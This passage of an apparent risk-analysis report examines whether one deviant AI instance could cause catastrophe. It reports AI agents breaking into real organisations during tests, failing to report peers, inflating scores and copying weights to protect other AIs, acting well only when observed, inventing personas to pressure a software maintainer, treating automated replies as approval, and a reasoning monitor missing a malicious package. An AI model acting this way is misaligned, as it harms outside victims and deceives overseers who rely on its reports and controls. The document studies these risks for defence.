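The investigators say it is hard to know how difficult some of the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The coordination was often muddled. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another asked everyone to leave a shared file alone, but somebody then overwrote it. Several were wrongly confident that they could predict when their systems would reset.

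It is less clear that the break-in itself depended on having many agents. One agent found both the credentials and the first flaw, though it was looking because the founder had raised the idea on the board. A lone instance with the same ability might have got that far. Having hundreds of agents made the attack faster and broader, and some could continue when others stopped. The agents could coordinate, but partners like these would both help and hinder an instance whose plan needed secrecy.

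### Refusals, and reports that nobody made

Around 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board didn't take part in the attack, but not all of them refused. At most 53 of them belonged to the group of 533 that had been there for hours beforehand. Many of the others had stopped running before the attack started, so they never had the chance to refuse.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part at all because it judged the activity malicious. Another considered it a huge ethical risk to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to their private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed. The vetoing agent has the same name as the one that found the credentials and the first flaw, so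 it was apparently willing to break into a company's servers despite objecting to the email.

The agents had limits, although the limits were strange. Most knew the attack was outside their instructions, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something far more harmful, such as releasing a pathogen. That is very different from breaking into a company to pass a test, so we can't use the 90% rate for the break-in to predict the rate for a release.

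Reporting matters more than refusal, because a refusal denies a deviant instance one helper while a report could end its plan. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One decided that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to reach anybody and didn't look for one. An agent that saw a private key in some logs did call for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board.

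This undermines what should be the optimists' best argument. If a deviant instance approaches N others, and each independently has a probability w of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − w)^N. Pessimists use the same formula for catastrophes, but here it favours the defenders, because one report is enough.

| Chance that each instance reports | 10 approached | 100 approached | 700 approached |
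|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

If just 1% of instances were willing to report a conspiracy, one involving 700 instances would almost certainly be exposed. But none of about 1,200 agents made a report. If they had decided independently, the 95% bound would put w, the share willing to report, below 0.25%. Their decisions were not independent, because each agent could see hundreds of others continuing, and one justified continuing partly because its peers were doing so.

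The bound also applies to an unusual setting, in which the agents had no user to talk to and OpenAI had given them no channel for raising the alarm. An assistant talking with a person can report a suspicious message in one sentence. Giving every agent an easy way to report, and making sure somebody reads the reports, might raise w a great deal with little effort. Even a rise from 0.1% to 1% would greatly change the values in the middle column of the table.

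There is some evidence that instances will report misconduct if a person asks them to, although those that took part in the attack volunteered nothing. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search the transcripts. Those instances produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it about wrongdoing by other instances of the same model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and may have given too charitable a picture. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said that the team doesn't believe Sol deceived them, though they have no way to confirm it.

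### Experiments on protecting other AIs

However, a model assigned to watch another AI won't necessarily do so honestly. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would act against another AI when their job required it. They gave eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, routine office tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown if done properly.

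In one task, the model under test marks 20 of the other AI's answers, which the researchers chose so that the other AI should fail. The company will retire the other AI if its score is too low. In a variation, the model can also reach a settings file that controls whether the shutdown happens. In another task, the model has to clear files, including the other AI's weights, from a server that is about to close. Before starting, the model is told about its past dealings with the other AI, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody tells the model to protect the other AI, a point that Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, emphasised in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

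All eight models protected the other AI at least some of the time. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown, behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching, or copied its weights to another server. They did this more often for cooperative partners, in up to 99% of runs, but they also did it for partners they recognised as uncooperative.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a second team's attempt to reproduce the results on five of the models, found the same trend in most scenarios, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust score. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran their own tests on that model, they also got different results. The effect is probably real, but the 99% shouldn't be treated as a stable property of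 any model.

The replication team then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models they tested, the human got about as much protection as the AI had. Protecting both looks more like a reluctance to get a colleague fired than loyalty to other AIs. That reluctance is still a bad quality in a monitor, but it gives little reason to expect AIs to side with each other against people.

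The other AI's offence was also mostly poor work. People who are generous to a weak colleague would often be horrified at concealing a colleague's attack on a hospital, so these experiments are weak evidence of how a monitor would treat a deviant instance that it caught doing serious harm. Some models, especially the two Claude ones, occasionally refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. An operator can see a refusal and give the job to someone else, but an inflated mark looks like an honest one.

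The evidence is mixed on whether the problem will fade by itself. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected the other AI more than larger ones did, with some exceptions. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect it more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it noticed the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead, so understanding the instructions better wouldn't fix that.

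The team also followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of its training. The rates of four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1% at the three stages, so training barely reduced the total. But copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5%. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have concluded that the training worked. The pattern may not hold for large models.

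*Colosseum* (2026) takes a different approach to the same problem, that collusion can be hard to recognise. It gives agents tasks with a common goal, such as dividing up software jobs or arranging transfers of hospital patients. It then measures their regret, meaning how far the result falls short of the best one available, and has a judge rate their conversations for signs of collusion. Using both measures helps to separate agents that only talk about favouring each other from agents whose choices do damage. The researchers observed collusive patterns in leading models, and they call collusion that arises without an instruction "unprompted collusion". For someone guarding against a deviant instance, results are safer to monitor than conversations, since conspirators can keep their conversation innocent more easily than they can hide a bad outcome.

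### How fast a practice spreads

Even if most instances would refuse a harmful request, the idea behind it could spread through a shared space and reach the few that wouldn't. On the Hugging Face message board, investigators could trace some harmless habits from agent to agent, which gives a rough idea of how fast a harmful idea could spread.

On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, and others replied and set up their own mailboxes. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through them. On the morning of 13 July, after an agent accidentally impersonated another, one agent started digitally signing its messages so that readers could check who had sent them. Within two hours and 20 minutes, 18 more agents had posted the keys needed to do the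 same.

The signatures spread in a morning because they solved a problem for many agents at once. The first mailbox went unused, but a second one caught on only hours later. If a deviant instance posts a harmful suggestion, everybody may ignore it, but the post stays up without further effort and somebody may read it later. After 13 July, another set of agents came across the board and copied the use of signatures from agents that had posted there before them.

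If a deviant instance recruits others through notes, deleting the notes may not be enough. *PROVE* (2026), a paper on training agents not to collude over long tasks, cites two relevant studies. One, by Das, Tay and colleagues, is about misalignment that spreads itself between AI agents, and its title includes the phrase "auditing or disabling memory is not enough". The other, by Cahyono, is about collusion that persists after the incentive for it has gone and the partner has been replaced. If those findings hold in systems like OpenAI's, an operator who removes the deviant instance and wipes its files might still have a problem in the remaining instances.

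Keeping instances apart would prevent all of this, and OpenAI had meant to do so. After agents' heavy use of a shared system caused an outage on 4 July, the company investigated, and on 6 July it moved to a fresh copy, which erased the messages on the June board. It restarted the tests the next day, and the new boards appeared on 8 July. Cotra told Axios that relying only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they still have the same motives. She wants developers to find ways to train models that have no wish to cheat. A more modest step would be to remove impossible tasks from the tests, or at least let an agent say that a task is impossible without failing it, which would raise H above zero for the agents most likely to join.

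## How much damage could one instance do by cyberattack?

Without help from other instances, an AI instance can still write a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another and runs at its victims' expense. An AI model is much harder to copy. The larger model in Air and colleagues' tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, whereas WannaCry, a worm that disrupted hospitals in 2017, took up a few megabytes and ran on office computers. A worm also does the same thing on every machine, so its behavior can't drift from the original plan, and it keeps spreading after the run that wrote it has ended.

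An attacker gains little by releasing a worm on many computers at once. Suppose the number of infected computers doubles every hour. Starting from one computer, the worm passes 200,000 in about 18 hours. Starting from 100, it gets there less than seven hours sooner. The optimists' argument that a lone instance has few resources is therefore much weaker here than in a contest for computing power. The attacker mainly needs a weakness that many computers share.

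A worm is ordinary software, not an AI instance, so an instance that releases one is still acting alone, even if the worm infects a million computers.

### Damage from worms and faulty updates

| Event | Who was behind it | Reach | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | One graduate student | About 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million (US General Accounting Office) |
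| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | One young programmer | Millions of computers | $8.75 billion (Computer Economics, a consultancy) |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korean state hackers; US prosecutors have charged three | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Up to $4 billion (Cyence, a risk-modelling firm) |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military intelligence; US prosecutors have charged six officers | Organisations in more than 60 countries | More than $10 billion (the White House) |
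| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | One company, by accident | 8.5 million Windows computers (Microsoft) | $5.4 billion at the largest US companies alone (Parametrix, an insurer) |

Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student, said he only wanted to find out how big the internet was, but a mistake in his program made it infect the same computers repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. Onel de Guzman, who wrote ILOVEYOU in the Philippines, told the journalist Geoff White two decades later that he had worked alone and wanted other people's passwords so that he could get online for free. Neither man was trying to cause a disaster, but ILOVEYOU may have done billions of dollars' worth of damage.

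These estimates are rough, however. Computer Economics estimated the cost of Melissa, a similar 1999 email virus with a single author, at $1.1 billion, while the FBI put the cleanup cost at $80 million. Much of any such total is lost working time, and California's threshold is for property damage, so ILOVEYOU might not meet it. NotPetya is much more likely to meet it because it destroyed data on the computers it reached.

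It is also hard to say how many people a large attack requires. The nine men whom prosecutors charged over WannaCry and NotPetya probably did not include everyone who worked on either attack. Both worms used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and an unknown group had leaked, so people with no part in the attacks did much of the most skilled work. An AI instance could use other people's work in the same way.

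CrowdStrike, which sells security software, crashed its customers' computers by sending them a faulty update, with no attacker or worm involved. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A software supplier can reach millions of computers at once because its customers trust its updates and install them automatically. An attacker can use the same route by slipping harmful code into a popular product, which is called a *supply-chain attack*. Two AI runs attempted this on real software in 2026.

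### AI runs that attacked real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by Claude models during tests that asked them to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a secret. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

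| Incident | Did one run act alone? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 breaks into a real company that shares its fictional target's name | Yes, in each of four separate runs | It wanted only the secret that the test had asked for |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package, which runs on 15 systems | Yes | The package registry removed it within about an hour |
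| An internal Anthropic model breaks into one company after scanning about 9,000 targets | Yes | It realised that the target was real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 takes over a third party's machine | Yes | Its token budget ran out |
| Claude Mythos 5 tries to plant malicious code in an open-source project during AISI's test | At first, but later runs used what it left behind | A student's warning, the project's maintainer and AISI's shutdown |
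| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on the Medicare portal | Reports mention one agent | Unclear |

The victims' defences explain very little of the last column. Anthropic initially reached two of the three companies in its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

Each of Anthropic's runs was a single instance working alone. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or to hide what they were doing. Thirty-four hours is a long time for one instance to sustain a harmful effort, but the models were pursuing a task somebody had given them, not a plan of their own.

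The four Opus 4.7 runs are a small example of copies failing in the same way without contact. Each failed to reach the fictional company, attacked the real one, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of customer data. All four recognised at some point that the company was real, and none stopped for that reason.

Identity checks delayed the attack for most of the Mythos 5 run that published the package, but didn't prevent it. Such checks also gave models trouble in RepliBench. The model settled on its plan by about the 69th of its 1,881 actions but didn't publish the package until around the 1,400th, because it couldn't open the accounts it needed. It looked for a phone number to register with and tried unsuccessfully to get money for one before it found a way around the problem. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that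 install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database. The run timed out while the model was preparing a second malicious package.

The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because the model kept attacking in most of the new versions when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that in the January case, Opus 4.6 also tried to stop. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that the task was now impossible. The abort command failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model broke into somebody else's machine only after that. A working abort command might have prevented the incident.

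AISI's case was more alarming because the agent targeted people as well as computers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with internet access deliberately allowed and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

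Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the maintainer into approving the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. The agent used another false account to try to discredit him. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual data transfers, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

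This agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. This recruitment did not produce a successful attack, but it makes AISI's incident weaker evidence than Anthropic's about what a lone instance can do.

Another copy would probably have done the same. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. That is an improvement, but 30% is still a very high rate in a situation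 that has already occurred by accident. Before doing harm, the newer models also always stated that their environment was simulated, which was true in this experiment.

Anthropic's searches give the first rough measurements of how rare such behaviour is. The first search found it in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found the same four incidents, seven runs in total, and nothing else as severe. That is about one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because most of the 481 million runs had no task that involved attacking anything, and many had no way to reach the outside world. The searches may also have missed some cases, since the first missed the January incident and the second relied on Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged. None of the seven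 runs was an attempt at a catastrophe, so the rates don't directly measure how rare such attempts are.

### How capable are the strongest models?

In these incidents the models mostly exploited weak passwords and similar lapses. AISI tests models against better defences on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. In April 2026 it ran Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network, which the model completed in three out of ten attempts. In May the best result was six out of ten. That rise alone could be luck, because an improvement at least that large would appear about 18% of the time if the true success rate had not changed.

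The results on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, are much less likely to be due to luck. AISI built the range over five months with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike the earlier ranges, it has strong protections and no way in planted by its designers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

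The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. If the daily risk of discovery is 6.7%, as Air and colleagues' figure implies, a 15-hour intrusion would have a 4% chance of being discovered.

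That 4% is probably too low for a well-defended target. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff watched the network or responded to alarms. Help Net Security reports that AISI turned off one of Windows' strongest protections because it did not work properly in the simulation, that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results don't apply to the public versions of these models, which run with safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the result is no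 evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. However, it also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Breaking into one network doesn't cause a billion dollars of damage. A single instance that attacked one company after another, taking 15.4 hours for each, could get through about 570 in a year. It would need to cost each company about $1.8 million to reach $1 billion. A large company could plausibly lose that much, but at a 5% daily risk of discovery, the instance would have about a one in 135 million chance of lasting the year. The damage would also be spread over hundreds of separate incidents, while the statutes set their threshold for a single incident. A lone instance would therefore have to reach many victims at once, through either a flaw they share or a supplier they all trust.

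AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which one AI attempted an ordinary hacking exercise while another simulated the whole outside world. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. These rates measure willingness more than skill, because the simulated world may be much easier to fool than real developers are.

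Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated the reply as approval, even after noting that it was probably automated. Help Net Security also reports that the model still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were permitted targets.

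Clear instructions helped only briefly in Anthropic's experiments. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. AISI's main reservation about its own result is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that the world was simulated and behaved differently because of it.

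OpenAI's own rating is consistent with AISI's tests. GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for hacking, the top level in its scheme for grading dangerous abilities. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the model can "develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists when the attack begins. Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the WannaCry attack, so that attack depended on slow patching as well as on a leaked government tool. An instance that can find its own zero-days doesn't need slow patching or a leaked tool.

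### Between fifteen computers and a billion dollars

The damage so far is tiny compared with the lowest tier of catastrophe. Dividing Cyence's upper estimate for WannaCry by 200,000 computers gives $20,000 per computer. Dividing Parametrix's estimate of the loss from the CrowdStrike failure by 8.5 million computers gives $635. That is too low, because the loss covers only the largest companies while the 8.5 million computers include everyone's. At those rates, an attack would have to hit between 50,000 and 1.6 million computers to cause $1 billion of damage, and the Mythos 5 package reached 15.

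However, that gap doesn't measure how close the model came. Mythos 5 gave its package a name that only its fictional target was supposed to use, so nobody but automatic scanners had any reason to install it. The same harmful code inside a popular package might have reached many thousands of computers in the same hour. The agent in AISI's test targeted an existing project, and one alert student and one careful maintainer stood in its way. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

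More instances don't necessarily do more damage either. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to get a test result. They got into dozens of its servers, but OpenAI says they did not affect customer data or interrupt the service, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, IBTimes UK reports. That would be at least a hundred times the statutory threshold, but Amodei was describing a swarm. One instance could start a botnet, but to keep it going the instance would have to keep doing new work, alone, against thousands of people and their AI agents as they studied the botnet and cleaned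 up infected machines. A botnet that lasted only a weekend could still do over $1 billion of damage, as WannaCry apparently did.

People may also blame AI for failures that it didn't cause. After outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators found a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, but no evidence of AI involvement. AI's role was clearer in Britain, where Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. Engadget doesn't say whether a person directed the hack.

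The other part of the threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, is harder to reach with software alone. WannaCry hit dozens of English hospital trusts, and the UK National Audit Office estimated that it led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) studied hospital records from that week and found no rise in deaths. An attack that kept power or water off for a long time could be far deadlier. No worm has come close to causing the lasting outages across many countries that the middle tier would require.

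### Patches, backups and defenders with the same models

A worm, like a population of self-copying AIs, grows only if each copy makes more than one other. If an infected computer tries to infect c others before somebody cleans it, and a fraction v of them have the flaw the worm exploits, c × v must be greater than 1. If c is 20, defenders stop the growth once 95% of computers have the fix, but if c is 1,000, they need 99.9%. Fast worms are dangerous because each infected computer can try many others before anybody reacts.

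AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, as it appears to have done with PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* reports that teams at OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Calif, found and helped to fix two critical, decade-old flaws in PHP. Wiz said that one researcher with AI tools had done in a week what would previously have taken a world-class team months. *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (McHugh and Burrows, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker. The teams kept the flaws secret from late August until 21 October, when a fix was ready.

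Once the fix was published, attackers knew where to look. Within a couple of days the internet company Cloudflare had seen millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Governments from Australia to Finland took websites offline rather than leave them exposed, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code*, and some sites may stay vulnerable for months. The number of software flaws discovered worldwide is on course to double in 2026, which would give defenders twice as many fixes to install.

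Attackers have automated this race too. Geekweek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi*, a Polish news report, describes a Google investigation of a system that turned newly published fixes into working attacks and stole data from its victims, many of them French websites, without human help. A Russian-speaking operator appears to have set it up. The system used several agents, all obeying their owner, so none was deviant. But the case shows that software can now carry out every step from a published fix to stolen data, which helps explain why Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours.

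Defenders can set thousands of instances to search the same software as a lone instance, and they can start first. But they have to find nearly every serious flaw. If a program has 100 serious flaws and defenders find each one with 99% probability, there is still a 63% chance that they miss at least one. The lone instance would then have to find one of the few flaws that a far larger effort had missed, which is unlikely for any particular program but less unlikely across all the software in the world.

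Early access to new models helps defenders less against a deviant instance than against criminals. Companies with early access can fix flaws before the rest of the world has a model as good, and comparable open-weight models arrive months later. But a deviant instance of the newest model could attack before those flaws are fixed. All of Anthropic's and AISI's incidents happened in tests with the usual hacking safeguards off, and some involved models not yet public. An internal test is therefore one of the likelier places for a dangerous attack to begin.

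Developers can stop many of these attacks at the source. Anthropic says that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. But one set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 package because the model had wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

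When prevention fails, the damage depends on how quickly victims can rebuild. NotPetya wrecked the computer network of the Danish shipping company Maersk, whose chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. They managed this partly through luck. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the worm had destroyed every online copy of the data that controlled access to the network. The only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken an office offline before the worm arrived.

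## Could one instance cause a deadly epidemic?

Maersk could rebuild its network in ten days because a clean copy of its data had survived, but infected people can't be restored from a backup. Otherwise an epidemic resembles a computer worm, because each victim can pass the disease on and one release can reach millions of people. If cases double every five days, one infection becomes a million in about 100 days. Starting with 100 infections would shorten that by about 33 days. The number of victims therefore depends very little on the number of attackers.

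An epidemic, like a computer worm, keeps spreading only while each case causes more than one other on average. Immunity limits an epidemic as software patches limit a worm, but it takes longer to arrive. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccine nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is about 300,000 times the lowest tier of catastrophe, the 50 deaths in California's law, but only about a fiftieth of the middle tier, a tenth of humanity or 800 million people. Estimates for the 1918 influenza range from 17 million to 100 million deaths, or roughly 1% to 6% of the people then alive, which is also short of the middle tier. An epidemic would probably have to be worse than any pandemic of the past century to reach that tier.

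### What a software agent lacks

An AI instance could write a computer worm itself, because a worm is a file, but it has no biological materials or laboratory with which to make a pathogen. It would need a person to do the physical work, or automated equipment that somebody else had built and stocked.

Past attempts suggest that making a deadly biological weapon is hard even for people. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists, and it tried for years to make biological weapons but killed no one with them. US investigators concluded that one man sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not conclusive. But the man they named was an experienced microbiologist at an army laboratory, and the anthrax did not spread from person to person.

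Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials for one, run unsupervised experiments to make a pathogen or released one. The more immediate risk it describes is that AI makes such work easier for people who already want to do it. It also discusses the possibility that agents with broad research goals and weak supervision might do something dangerous that nobody requested.

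An AI could be involved in an epidemic in three ways, and they differ in whose idea the harm is.

| Case | Who initiates the harm | Who does the physical work | Does it fall under the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance acts on its own initiative | The instance | A willing accomplice or automated equipment | Yes |
| An instance deceives an innocent person | The instance | Someone who does not know the purpose | Yes |
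| An instance helps a malicious person | The person | The person | Mostly no |

An instance that hires or deceives people is still acting without other instances. Helping a malicious person is harder to classify. An instance that a user tricks into helping is breaking its developer's rules, so it can count as deviant, and California's law covers expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the person supplies the intention and the labour, and might carry on with another model or without one, so this is a problem of misuse. Most of the evidence concerns misuse, but it also bears on cases where an instance hires or deceives people, because it measures how far an AI's advice can make up for a person's lack of skill.

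A plan that needs other people is also easier to discover. Suppose it depends on five people or companies, and each has a 30% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. All five stay silent about 17% of the time. If 5% of the undetected plans then succeed in the laboratory, about 0.8% of all plans succeed. These numbers are invented, but at the earlier rate of 3.65 attempts a year, they still imply a risk of about 3% a year. However, someone would report most of the failures, so governments and developers would get clearer warnings than they do from failed cyberattacks.

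An instance looking for somebody to deceive into doing dangerous laboratory work would also face a trade-off, because people with the skill to do the work are the most likely to recognise the danger, and people who wouldn't recognise it are likely to fail. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the Mythos 5 agent invented several people to win over one software maintainer, who still rejected its code. That is a single case, but it shows that an instance will try to deceive people and that an attentive expert can see through the deception.

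### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on unskilled people comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with no teaching except safety training, on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

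Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

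Nine untrained people out of 153 did complete the sequence in eight weeks. But the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry out a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves.

The trial is also an imperfect model of a lone instance because its participants decided what to do and consulted the AI when they wanted to. A deviant instance would have to run the project itself, through people who might not know its purpose. This could work better than the trial's arrangement, since the instance might choose experienced people, or worse, since it would see only what they reported.

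### Bad hands or bad advice?

People disagree about why the novices failed. They may have lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how gained through laboratory work, in which case better models might not help much. If the problem was bad advice from the models, novices could succeed with the next release.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and the research organisation RAND. One task they examined began with a planning stage done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the laboratory work with a plan that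 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had found a workable plan and done as well as the people who did, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful. Still, much of what looked like a lack of skill was due to bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect a future trial to find a larger effect because the newer models give better advice, but they have not tested whether novices who follow it get better results.

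Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), another SecureBio team, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the necessary skills are more basic than many people assume, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The novice trial partly supports them. More participants than expected succeeded at a task that the trial's researchers had thought depended on tacit knowledge, but far fewer succeeded at the harder tasks than experts had predicted.

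### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic divides biological and chemical risk into two levels. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

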